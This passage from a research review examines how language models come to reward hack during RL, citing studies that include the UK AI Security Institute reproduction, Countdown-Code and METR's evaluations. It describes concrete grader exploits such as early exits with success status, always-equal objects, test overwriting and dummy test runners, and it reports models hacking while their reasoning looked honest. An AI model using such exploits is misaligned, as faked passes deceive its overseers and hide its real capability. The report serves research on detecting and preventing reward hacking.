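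A training mix with one hacking document in a hundred resembles real pretraining more closely than a mix of only hacking documents, but that share is still almost certainly far higher than in any web crawl.

### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that experiment exactly, because the models and RL environments are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute published a version that uses open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model (20 and 120 billion), on competition programming problems whose grader was vulnerable to the same three exploits.

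Each model was trained for two passes on roughly 70,000 generated documents about the exploits, with no ordinary text mixed in. A short round of instruction tuning on 100,000 ordinary examples followed. Before this training, the Olmo models had received no post-training, whereas the GPT-OSS models were the versions that OpenAI had already post-trained and released.

Before RL, Golechha and colleagues tested separately whether the models knew about the exploits and whether they were inclined to use them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three specific exploits in 25 to 30 per cent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for models that were not. On coding tasks with no description of the exploits, models trained on the documents hacked very rarely, and the others never did. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the documents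 gave the models the knowledge but largely did not make them inclined to use it. When the prompt described the exploits in full, training on the documents made little difference to how often the Olmo models tried them, but the GPT-OSS models trained on the documents hacked more.

Even so small a rate can be enough for RL. They trained each model twice from the documents alone, and both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs. Neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. In other experiments, they described the exploits in the prompt during RL, with an explicit request not to use them:

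| Source of the knowledge | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Both learned to hack | Both learned to hack |
| Documents only | Both learned to hack | Neither learned to hack |
| Documents and prompt | Both learned to hack | Both learned to hack |

The combination in the last row resulted from a configuration mistake, but it shows that reading the documents had not made GPT-OSS incapable of learning the exploits.

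It is unclear why documents alone failed with GPT-OSS. OpenAI's post-training may have made these models so unlikely to try an exploit unprompted that RL had almost nothing to reinforce. The models may also have been good enough at the tasks to earn reward without exploits. Golechha and colleagues had trouble getting the 120-billion-parameter model to hack consistently in general, so its failure to hack may have little to do with the documents.

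The table has no row for models with neither documents nor hints because Golechha and colleagues report no such run. Their control runs used the same RL with the exploits disabled. That is the right comparison for measuring misalignment, but it can't show whether Olmo would have found early exits by itself. Olmo might have, since Qwen 3 4B learned the `run_tests()` hack with no added documents and no description of the flaw. The reproduction therefore shows that documents can be sufficient for the Olmo models, but not that they were necessary.

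### Extra exploration and KL penalties

Even for Olmo, adding the documents to the original RL recipe was not enough. Golechha and colleagues also had to encourage exploration by sampling and comparing more answers per problem and by loosening the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability.

The first change makes it more likely that a group contains an exploit at all. With an exploit rate of one in 2,000, a group of 16 answers includes at least one exploit about 0.8 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 about 3.1 per cent. The second change lets a rare token that led to a reward become common sooner. The researchers also switched to a harder collection of problems and filtered it until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them, which helped by leaving fewer honest solutions to compete with the exploits. Whether a model that knows about an exploit learns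 to use it habitually thus depends on how widely RL samples and how hard the problems are to solve honestly.

They also varied the KL penalty. With the exploits described in the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most of the three penalty settings tested, one of which was no penalty. In a wider set of runs, Olmo 32B learned to hack faster when the penalty was weaker. This fits the theory that the penalty slows all drift from the starting model but doesn't favour an honest pass over an exploit with the same reward.

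The main runs that used documents alone had no penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty would have kept the Olmo models from using what they had read. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues included a small penalty in their document-trained runs, and hacking still emerged.

The penalty also had an unexpected effect on the models' written reasoning. At the highest setting in the main comparison, Olmo models often reasoned as though working out an honest algorithm and then submitted an exploit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that this silent hacking may reflect memorization, since three fixed exploits are easy to memorize. They have only two pairs of runs to support this and don't claim to have established it. If they are right, reasoning that shows no sign of an exploit is only weak evidence that the model stumbled on it, because the model may have memorized it instead.

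### The same documents in other models

The result also appeared in models other than Olmo. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues trained base versions of four other models on documents about the testing environment. Two were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder series, one was from Google's Gemma and one was from Meta's Llama. They then applied clean instruction tuning and 500 steps of RL on hard programming problems. Hacking emerged in all four models, although the RL prompt never mentioned it.

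The models settled on different exploits even though they had learned about the same ones. Gemma and Llama favoured the early exit, the larger Qwen model favoured the `conftest.py` hook, and the smaller Qwen model took up the early exit later and less often. The Qwen models also hard-coded test answers, which was not one of the three mechanisms the researchers were tracking. So the models learned about several exploits from the documents, but something else determined which one each model came to favour, perhaps differences in their earlier training or chance events early in RL.

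Yuepeng Hu and colleagues also trained some models with RL but no documents, and others with documents but no RL. They tested only whether these models' code would lead other agents to hack, and it almost never did. This result would be expected if a model needed both the documents and RL to become a habitual hacker, but the evidence is indirect because they did not compare the models' own hacking rates.

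Another of their tests suggests that ordinary training had already taught one model something about these exploits. Before any RL, and without the documents, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could identify all three mechanisms as reward hacks in two-option questions. The test was easy because the right option explained how the exploit worked, for example that an exit call ends the process before any assertion runs, and recognizing an explanation takes less knowledge than coming up with the exploit during a task. In the UK reproduction, models that had not been given the documents mentioned an exploit unprompted in 0 to 7 per cent of answers, which is probably closer to how much of this knowledge an agent could use.

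*Shallow Beliefs* trained Llama 3.3 70B on problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using prompts that contained hints about the exploits. Even with these hints, the model learned to hack faster and more reliably when it was also trained on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Nearly every run with these documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The paper attributes the effect to both the facts in the documents and their positive tone. The tone may have mattered more, since the model could read about the exploits in its prompt either way.

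### From implanted documents to deployed models

A deployed model that exits a test run early might have learned to do so the way these Olmo models did. The experiments make this plausible but can't establish it for any particular model, because the researchers wrote documents about certain exploits and then built graders vulnerable to exactly those exploits. Ordinary training may lack this match, since a developer's pretraining text may describe many exploits that its graders block and omit flaws that its graders have.

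The amount of text is less of a problem than it appears. Golechha and colleagues trained each model on about 150 million tokens of documents, or 0.005 per cent of a corpus the size of Dolma (three trillion tokens). A real corpus could conceivably contain a fair amount of material about testing, exit codes and graders, but it would be scattered among everything else, whereas the researchers presented their documents all at once, near the end of training. Nathan Hu and colleagues, who used a similar method at Anthropic, say that grouping documents this way makes the facts in them artificially more salient.

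Later training differs too. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that they skipped several stages that commercial developers use, and their instruction tuning was short. The GPT-OSS models had been through a company's full post-training and were the closest of the four to deployed products. They were also the ones that did not learn to hack from documents alone.

### Demonstrations in Countdown-Code

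Worked examples teach an exploit more directly, and they can enter training by accident. Developers often train a smaller model on answers from a more capable one, keeping only answers that pass a check. If some of those answers passed by cheating, the smaller model also learns from the cheating.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment. The model must combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. One file holds the problem and another holds the code that checks the answer. The prompt asks the model to return edited versions of both, so it can pass by changing the target or by rewriting the checker to approve everything. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. A separate test shows whether the answer is correct for the original problem, and an answer that passes the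 check but fails this test is an exploit.

The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated without encouragement when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 answers that passed the check. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 per cent, were exploits. They trained six models on this set and then ran RL.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never hacked at the start of RL, but their hacking rates later peaked at 80 to 90 per cent. The rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. A small amount of cheating was therefore enough to prime some models strongly, but it had much less effect on others.

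Khalifa and colleagues provide the best evidence that the exploits caused the hacking. They removed the cheating answers from the demonstrations for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept the rest, and repeated the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly. Attribution researchers regard this remove-and-retrain comparison as ideal but can rarely run it for pretraining. It was practical here because there were few suspect examples and the team knew which ones they were.

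Knowledge from demonstrations was not always necessary, however. Khalifa and colleagues first ran RL on eight models with no demonstrations at all, and two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack anyway. The paper's introduction says that base models do not converge to near-total hacking, which may be true of the rate but gives the wrong impression about whether unprimed models hack. (The models without demonstrations were also mostly instruction-tuned models, not base models in the strict sense.)

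Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found a different exploit from the one in the demonstrations. In one example, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried several sums, suggested that the problem might contain a mistake, then settled on an expression equal to 175 and changed the target in the problem file to match. All of its exploits involved changing the target, and it never rewrote the checker. The primed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checker in nearly all of its exploits, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught a particular technique as well as a willingness to cheat. The two models differ in size, so another explanation is possible, but an exploit that matches the demonstrations so closely looks like recall.

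The model also became more willing to use exploits other than the one in the training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that were exploits rose from 3 to 38 per cent after both stages of training. These exploits mostly hard-coded the visible tests instead of rewriting the checker. A language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human readers was moderate to substantial.

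Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of exploits in a set of 2,000 demonstrations, using 5, 10 or 20 per cent. Three small models began hacking earlier with the larger shares than with the 5 per cent share. But in Qwen2.5-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19 per cent with the smallest share, well below the roughly 60 per cent that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached in final tests after RL alone. Although the two figures come from different kinds of measurement, they suggest that a mostly honest set of demonstrations can protect a model that would otherwise learn to cheat.

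### Documents that discuss hacking without showing it

Demonstrations of a hack change both what a model knows and how inclined it is to hack. A January 2025 study by Nathan Hu and colleagues came closer to changing only the inclination, by training models on documents that never demonstrate a hack. One set of documents described a fictional Claude that always hacks when it gets the chance, and the other described one that never does. Both sets mentioned reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models would reflect what the documents claimed and not merely their subject.

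Training on the first set raised one large model's hacking rate from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent on office-style tasks that tempted it to exaggerate or cut corners, and training on the second lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. A version of Claude Haiku showed a similar pattern, with rates of 4.1 per cent before training on either set, 7.2 per cent after the first and 2.9 per cent after the second. Two other models in the series did not fully follow the pattern. The criteria for a hack were loose, since an innocent answer could count as one for using pretentious language.

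A more serious exploit was to replace the function that tests a Python program. The prompt showed the grader's code, including comments that pointed out the flaw, so every model had the information it needed. After RL that rewarded only correct formatting, the model trained on pro-hacking documents attempted the exploit in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither set of documents and 0.01 per cent for one trained on the anti-hacking set. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03 per cent of cases.

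A fourfold increase would give a later RL run four times as many early exploits to reinforce, even though the documents had not taught the technique. More realistic post-training removed the difference and returned test overwriting to zero or nearly zero.

Nathan Hu and colleagues also ran RL in an artificial setting where the grader accepted both honest solutions and hacks. Every model came to hack more, including those not trained on the pro-hacking documents, so a grader that rewarded hacking was enough to increase it in this setting. The clearest effect of the documents was on the written reasoning, which mentioned maximizing reward much more often in models trained on them.

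### Raising hacking with hack-free answers

Training can increase hacking even when no answer in the training set is a hack. One group of researchers showed this with GPT-4o-mini, using programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a model could pass it only by special-casing it. Their system prompt encouraged special-casing, and the model special-cased the test in 28 per cent of its answers. The researchers discarded every answer that contained a hack, checked the rest partly by hand, and were left with 146 honest solutions.

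They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions but left out the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than before training. When they trained on honest solutions with the same prompt used for generation and training, hacking fell, as one would expect.

The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the solutions. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the tests, in about a third it stated an intention to pass them, and in a fifth it noted that a test was wrong. In one, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect expectations before deciding to write the correct logic first. Training on such text would make the model more likely to consider special-casing on later problems, and it would sometimes do it.

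To test whether the answers carried a hidden trace of the original prompt that only a closely related model could pick up, the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Every model still hacked more than it did after training without a change of prompt, so a trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not train on the solutions with the reasoning removed, which would have tested most directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

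*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up, reports that the same change of prompt strongly induces misbehaviour, while the opposite change, from a discouraging prompt to a more permissive one, can reduce it. GPT-4o-mini could already special-case a test when asked, so training changed how readily it used the exploit rather than introducing it. Searching the 146 solutions for hacks would not have revealed the cause. The original researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

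## Experiments that leave the exploit for the model to find

Researchers can also run reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with flawed graders without telling the model about the flaws. Any exploit that appears must then come from what the model already knew or from its own attempts. Qwen 3 4B's `run_tests()` hack came from such an experiment, but that grader had only one flaw, and the prompt named the function involved. Experiments in 2026 used larger models and many more flaws.

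### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS without hints

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes RL runs on two open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Yudelson and Ivanov studied whether a model that learns to hack from RL alone also becomes misaligned in other ways, and they found almost no sign that it does. The origin of the exploits was a secondary question.

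Yudelson and Ivanov took some of their training environments from existing sets of coding tasks, which they edited where necessary to make cheating possible, and built others from scratch with particular flaws. In most earlier experiments, one to three exploits worked on every problem, so a model could memorize one and ignore the task. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks called for more than a handful of strategies, and a model often had to look at how a task tested solutions before it could cheat.

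They used a curriculum to encourage exploration and changed the mix of environments as the models mastered some sooner than others. They applied a small length penalty but no KL penalty.

Both models found their first exploits fairly easily and went on to hack often. Kimi was harder to train, partly because it was less likely to hack at the start. On one set of repair tasks, GPT-OSS configured the test framework to skip every test, but Kimi never learned to cheat. In most of its hacking attempts, GPT-OSS reasoned about how to solve the problem, wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then reasoned at length about how to do so. Sometimes it had already tried an honest solution and failed. Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, even when it took several steps to get the contents of the test files.

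Yudelson and Ivanov say that the models discovered the hacks, meaning that nobody had told the models about them. Discovery on the four-step scale is stricter, because the working idea must also be missing from the training text. The table gives a likely place on that scale for each main kind of exploit.

| Exploit | Likely step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exiting early with a success status, returning an always-equal object, or configuring the test framework to skip tests | Recall | Published accounts describe these or close variants as ways to fake a pass |
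| Hard-coding expected outputs, overwriting tests, or wrapping a library function instead of reimplementing it | Recall | People cheat on programming exercises in these ways |
| Calculating answers before a timer starts | Recall or adaptation | It is a familiar way to flatter a speed test |
| Putting a fake Python module in place of a real one, or changing the code that Python runs at start-up | Adaptation | Documentation and bug reports explain the mechanism, usually without the cheating |
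| Splitting a forbidden word in two to get past a code checker | Adaptation | The same trick defeats many text filters |
| Working out which test is running and printing its stored answer | Recombination | It joins two known techniques |
| Saving data to a file and returning a short string as the "compressed" version | Recombination | Storing data under a short key is routine, but here it has to fool a compression test |
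| Replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success | Recombination | Each part is well known separately |

These placements are judgements about what programmers commonly publish, because neither developer has released its training text. A corpus search might well show that some of the exploits classed as recombinations were recalled. None of the exploits is a clear case of discovery, and the most frequent ones were among the most familiar. In the custom environment that produced most of this variety, GPT-OSS mainly overwrote tests or read the expected outputs and returned them, while Kimi mainly hard-coded outputs.

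### One bypass for many different tests

The dummy program in the last row is the best candidate for a new exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov built that environment so that no single exploit would work on every task. Many of its tests could not be overwritten or special-cased, and they expected a model to need real reasoning to evade them. But every test was a command that passed if it finished with exit status zero. GPT-OSS replaced the standard program that runs such commands with a dummy that does nothing but exit with status zero, so every test passed.

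To find this bypass, the model had to use a dependency that all the tests shared, which takes more than remembering that an exit status of zero means success. Still, the bypass combines ordinary parts. Unix systems include a small program that only reports success, and programmers who test scripts often substitute a fake version of another program. The bypass is only an adapted early exit if it is described loosely as a way to force the exit status to zero.

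The post gives two accounts of how important the bypass became. The main text attributes it to GPT-OSS alone and says it turned exploits that needed reasoning into one the model could memorize. An appendix says that both models found a universal exploit, which did not become dominant but might have with longer training. One possible reason it did not dominate is that the bypass earns no extra reward on tasks the model already passes by copying the expected outputs.

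Yudelson and Ivanov had not expected any exploit to work on all the tests, so the bypass lay outside the region that the designers had checked. That is what matters for extremal Goodhart, on the reading that best fits the definition. But Yudelson and Ivanov's surprise is not evidence that the idea was missing from the training text.

### Success and failure on new tasks

Yudelson and Ivanov tested the trained models on tasks they had kept out of RL, including coding problems with impossible tests and chess against a strong computer opponent. The trained models tried to hack much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often.

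One held-out task tested whether a model would speed up a parallel calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. Hacking on this task rose steadily over training, but mostly in a way the researchers had not expected. The model did long calculations before the timer started and reused the results while it ran. The post lists this exploit among those from training, so the model may have carried over a trick that RL had already rewarded rather than found a new one.

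On other tasks, the models missed exploits that the researchers considered obvious. In a maze task, a model could search the file system for the file containing the reward function. The few times it did, it exploited the function successfully, but it usually did not search very thoroughly. In a number-guessing task, both models chose the most rewarded action once they had found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. Transcripts often showed a model trying the first exploit it came up with and then stopping. In other cases, the model had misunderstood what the task would reward.

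Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of hacking strategies and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive to seek reward. Hacking increased mostly on tasks that resembled the training tasks or where the scoring was obvious, whereas a general drive should have increased it fairly evenly wherever there was a reward to game.

This interpretation is plausible, but the paper acknowledges several alternatives. The length penalty may have discouraged exploration, almost all of the training tasks were in software engineering, and the runs may have been too short or badly tuned. The models were able to search, since in the training environments they tried one strategy after another until something worked, but they searched much less on unfamiliar tasks. A model that stops after one familiar idea will seldom find an unfamiliar exploit except by accident.

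### EleutherAI's 26 exploits

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its testbed around a fixed list of exploits, which makes it easier to measure how far hacking spreads from one kind of exploit to another. The testbed has about 750 programming problems, 26 vulnerable graders, and a secure grader that checks whether a solution is honest. The easiest exploit only requires the model to include a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submission, so the submitted code can change those inputs to a case it can answer correctly.

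Each problem description contains a hint from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit. EleutherAI disguised the hints as specifications, logs or error messages, so the model has to infer the exploit, but from clues placed there deliberately.

EleutherAI first tried RL with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs gave the model feedback on a first attempt. Hacking still rose very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked the model to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the vulnerable and secure graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstated hacking, because some vulnerable graders had so few tests that faulty programs passed without using an exploit.

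The smaller Qwen 3 4B learned the `run_tests()` hack within about 100 steps, but that hack worked on every problem. With 26 kinds of exploit, learning from one success helps on only a small share of the problems unless the model generalizes to other exploits.

Fine-tuning suggests that Qwen generalizes poorly to using new kinds of exploit unasked, although it finds them about as well as GPT-OSS when prompted. EleutherAI trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the held-out ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5 per cent.

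Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were a few exceptions. For example, the two models managed to replace functionality with a mock only after training on other exploits. Even this may not have been a new ability, since a small sample can miss rare successes.

### Whether reasoning about an exploit precedes its use

If models find exploits by looking for weaknesses in the grader, they should reason about a weakness before they exploit it. If an exploit begins as an accident or as a piece of familiar code, a model may use it before understanding why it works.

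In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang measured both during RL. They trained seven open-weight models on competition programming problems with the same three exploits as in the UK reproduction, but without documents or hints. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass them without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers.

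For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the score for judging correctness crossed a fixed threshold at about step 27, the score for predicting what the tests would accept at about step 47, and the score for explaining an exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164, the first point at which the model hacked in at least 25 per cent of its answers in two consecutive evaluations. Beigi and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model to reason about the grader before it starts hacking visibly.

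That conclusion holds for habitual hacking, but not necessarily for the first use of an exploit. In the study's example, the model returned an always-equal object at step 40, more than 60 steps before its explanations of exploits crossed the threshold. Its reasoning described how the object would equal the target, and the model believed this was a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure whether the solution was correct. By step 140 it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

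This is only one example, but broader figures show the same change. When the model assessed a fixed set of exploits, it presented them as correct solutions in 82 per cent of cases at step 40 and in 14 per cent at step 200. This model seems to have learned the technique first, then recognised that it was a cheat, and only later used it frequently. That order would be natural if the model had learned how to build such an object from ordinary Python code, and RL then taught it that the object earned rewards.

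EleutherAI found a similar order in a follow-up with GPT-OSS 20B, although it used fine-tuning on examples of exploits instead of RL. Early in training, the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Later, this was true of only 32 of 192. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as deliberate. Four kinds of exploit, generally more complicated ones, appeared only at later checkpoints. But a word search can miss deliberate exploits, because a model can plan to make an object equal to the target without using any of those words.

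Beigi and colleagues also found that once a model hacks regularly, its ability to explain an exploit can rise before its use of that exploit does. At about step 180, they copied the model and continued RL with two of the three exploits blocked. Within 60 steps, it was using the remaining exploit in 49 to 61 per cent of its answers, depending on which one they had left open. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. In another branch, they blocked all three, so further cheating would have required a fourth exploit. In discussing that branch, they describe the model's ability to explain exploits but don't say whether it found a new one.

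### Why GPT-OSS hacked in one experiment and not in another

GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack when Yudelson and Ivanov told it nothing. For Golechha and colleagues, it did not learn to hack even after training on tens of thousands of documents that described the exploits. The main differences are these:

| | UK reproduction, documents only | RL-only study |
|---|---|---|
| Information about exploits | About 70,000 documents | None |
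| Tasks | Hard competition programming problems | A varied set of mostly software tasks |
| Exploits available | Three, each usable on any problem | Many, often specific to a task |
| Encouragement to explore | More answers per problem and looser limits on updates | A curriculum and a changing mix of tasks |
| KL penalty | None | None |
| Result for GPT-OSS 120B | No hacking learned in two runs | Frequent hacking |

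The model probably did not fail because it was unaware of the exploits, since the same model learned to hack in the UK environment when the prompt described the exploits. A KL penalty cannot explain the failure either, because neither experiment used one.

The kinds of exploit available probably mattered most. In the RL-only study, GPT-OSS mainly overwrote tests or returned stored answers, and neither was among the three exploits in the UK environment. An agent can find test files and stored answers by looking through the task's files, but it has to come up with an early exit or an always-equal object itself.

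The curriculum could have helped by providing easy exploits early. Suppose a model hacks once in 100 attempts at an easy task and once in 100,000 at a hard one. Ten thousand attempts at the easy task would give RL about 100 hacks to reinforce, but 10,000 attempts at the hard task would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing none. If learning on the easy task raised the rate on the hard one to one in 1,000, the next 10,000 attempts at the hard task would produce about ten hacks. EleutherAI's results suggest that GPT-OSS generalizes in this way, since training on some kinds of exploit made it more likely to use others.

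The exploration settings are a less convincing explanation, because Golechha and colleagues had already increased exploration. They also gave GPT-OSS a short course of ordinary instruction tuning after training it on the documents, and skipped training in extended reasoning. These choices may have weakened the model's tendency to reason at length about whether and how to cheat. Chance could also be the explanation, since there were only two runs. Researchers could test these explanations by changing one element at a time, for example by adding the UK problems to the end of the RL-only curriculum.

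Beigi and colleagues' results help fill another gap in the UK reproduction, which reported no run without documents or hints. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and similarly sized Qwen and Llama models all ended up hacking in 45 to 50 per cent of their answers, with the same three exploits and no documents. The OLMo model seems to be from an earlier generation than the UK team's, and the reward gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Even so, these runs make it doubtful that the UK team's Olmo models needed the documents to learn to hack.

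### Exploits that nobody taught in the experiment

None of these experiments controlled what the models had read before RL, so a model may have recalled an exploit from pretraining even though the researchers did not teach it. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggests pretraining text now includes material about coding agents that hack. The commenter thinks this is unlikely to have affected GPT-OSS but might have affected Kimi K2.5.

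Earlier RL is another possible source. Both models had been through their developers' post-training, and a model can keep what it learned about exploits after it has stopped using them. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to an honest grader, its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its ability to explain exploits barely changed. After they switched it back to the flawed grader, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's training left GPT-OSS with similar dormant knowledge. If it did, the model would have learned to hack quickly in a later experiment without discovering anything.

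### An exploit in an invented language

A more decisive experiment would use an exploit that no text could have described. Researchers could invent a programming language or a tool interface, write a manual covering everything needed for honest work, and plant a flaw in the grader. To rule out recall, the flaw would have to be arbitrary as well as new. If the invented language just had a new word for exiting with a success status, a model that used it to cheat would have adapted the known early-exit exploit.

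For instance, suppose every line of a program in the invented language has a number, and the grader accepts any program whose line numbers add up to a multiple of 997. Nothing in the training text connects this property with passing a test. If models choose line numbers roughly at random, about one program in 997 will have the property, so the researchers know the exploit's approximate base rate in advance. At that rate, 50,000 answers in an RL run would include about 50 accidental passes for training to reinforce.

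If the grader's code were hidden, a model could find this exploit only by trial and error. If the model could read the code, it could also find the exploit by reasoning, and a rate far above one in 997 before any RL would be evidence that it had. In both cases, the model might still benefit from the general idea, present in its training text, that graders have odd weaknesses worth looking for. Researchers could estimate how much familiar techniques contribute by repeating the experiment with a flaw based on the invented language's stop instruction. If the model quickly learned to use the stop instruction but never the line numbers, its apparent ability to find exploits would be mostly adaptation of familiar techniques.

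Published experiments have tested parts of this design. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the exploit was to answer with an odd number, and the prompt hinted at this. A model from late in RL followed the hint more often than one from early in RL or the released version of OpenAI's o3. The model is unlikely to have learned this exploit from training text, but it could get the idea from the prompt. EleutherAI's exploit with the special comment has the same limitation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models learned through RL to manipulate a score field that the environment left exposed. Changing one's own score is a very old idea, though the particular field may have been new.

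*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) came closer. The researchers added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted new bugs in the source code of five. The models could read the code, but the researchers did not train them on these games or point out the bugs. GPT-OSS 120B exploited a bug in 44 per cent of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 40 per cent, compared with an average of about 35 per cent for the 12 models tested. Each figure rests on about 25 runs, so it is approximate. When the researchers hid a file containing a game's answer, the two models opened it much less often than they exploited the bugs, in 11 and 1.8 per cent of runs respectively.

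These results show that the models can, without further RL, exploit a specific flaw that did not exist when they were trained, but the underlying ideas may not have been new. The games included well-known puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, the file commands imitated standard ones, and a newly written bug may still be of a very common type. The automatic check also records only that a model exploited a bug, so it can't distinguish a model that found the flaw in the code from one that triggered it by accident.

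## What exploits observed in frontier agents show

Developers and outside evaluators also report exploits that turned up in ordinary training and testing. Nobody controlled what these models had read, so researchers can only infer an exploit's origin from the exploit itself and the agent's logs. Older systems that learned without human text are a useful comparison because they can't have copied an exploit from anyone.

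### Exploits in systems that never read anything

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes examples from a collection of about 60. The circling boat mentioned earlier, from the game Coast Runners, earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it hit the same ones repeatedly. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. Another agent was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. A simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

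In all these cases, the agents found the exploit by trying varied movements and repeating the ones that scored. OpenAI, which ran the boat experiment, pointed out that an agent trained on human demonstrations would have tried to finish the race, because nearly all human players do. Imitating people would therefore have kept the boat agent from using its exploit, but the human examples that a coding agent learns from include other people's exploits.

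Evolved programs are similar, except that their variation comes from random mutation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions a tic-tac-toe program that evolved an unintended way to win.

Tourists use a trick like the robot hand's when they pose for photographs in which they seem to hold up a distant tower. The hand's controller had no access to that precedent, so it discovered the trick itself.

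These systems had only a few controls and could try them an enormous number of times. An exploit in a modern test environment may need a dozen correct commands in the right order, which random variation would practically never produce. A language model can produce them because it has learned from text what the commands do. The older cases therefore show that variation and reward are enough to find an exploit, but not that language models find theirs this way.

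Krakovna and colleagues place exploits like these on the same spectrum as welcome surprises, such as the move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that astonished human experts in its match against Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to tell the two apart. AlphaGo first trained on records of human games, so its move shows that a system that starts by imitating people can still go beyond its examples.

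### Cheating rates in METR's evaluations

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an influential account of exploits in language-model agents in June 2025, mainly about OpenAI's o3. In the figures Rogero reprints from it, the agent hacked in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt. It hacked in 95 per cent when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and in 70 per cent when asked not to reward hack. These figures are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and the differences between prompts could be chance.

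METR found a similar rate in another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) covers tests of the model on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the model tried to hack in about 80 per cent of attempts and used various elaborate methods to extract the grading rubric from the testing software.

Rates this high show that cheating had become typical of these models on these tasks, but not how it began.

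METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one kind of cheating, the model put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

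The cheating made it almost impossible to state how capable the model was. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
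| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

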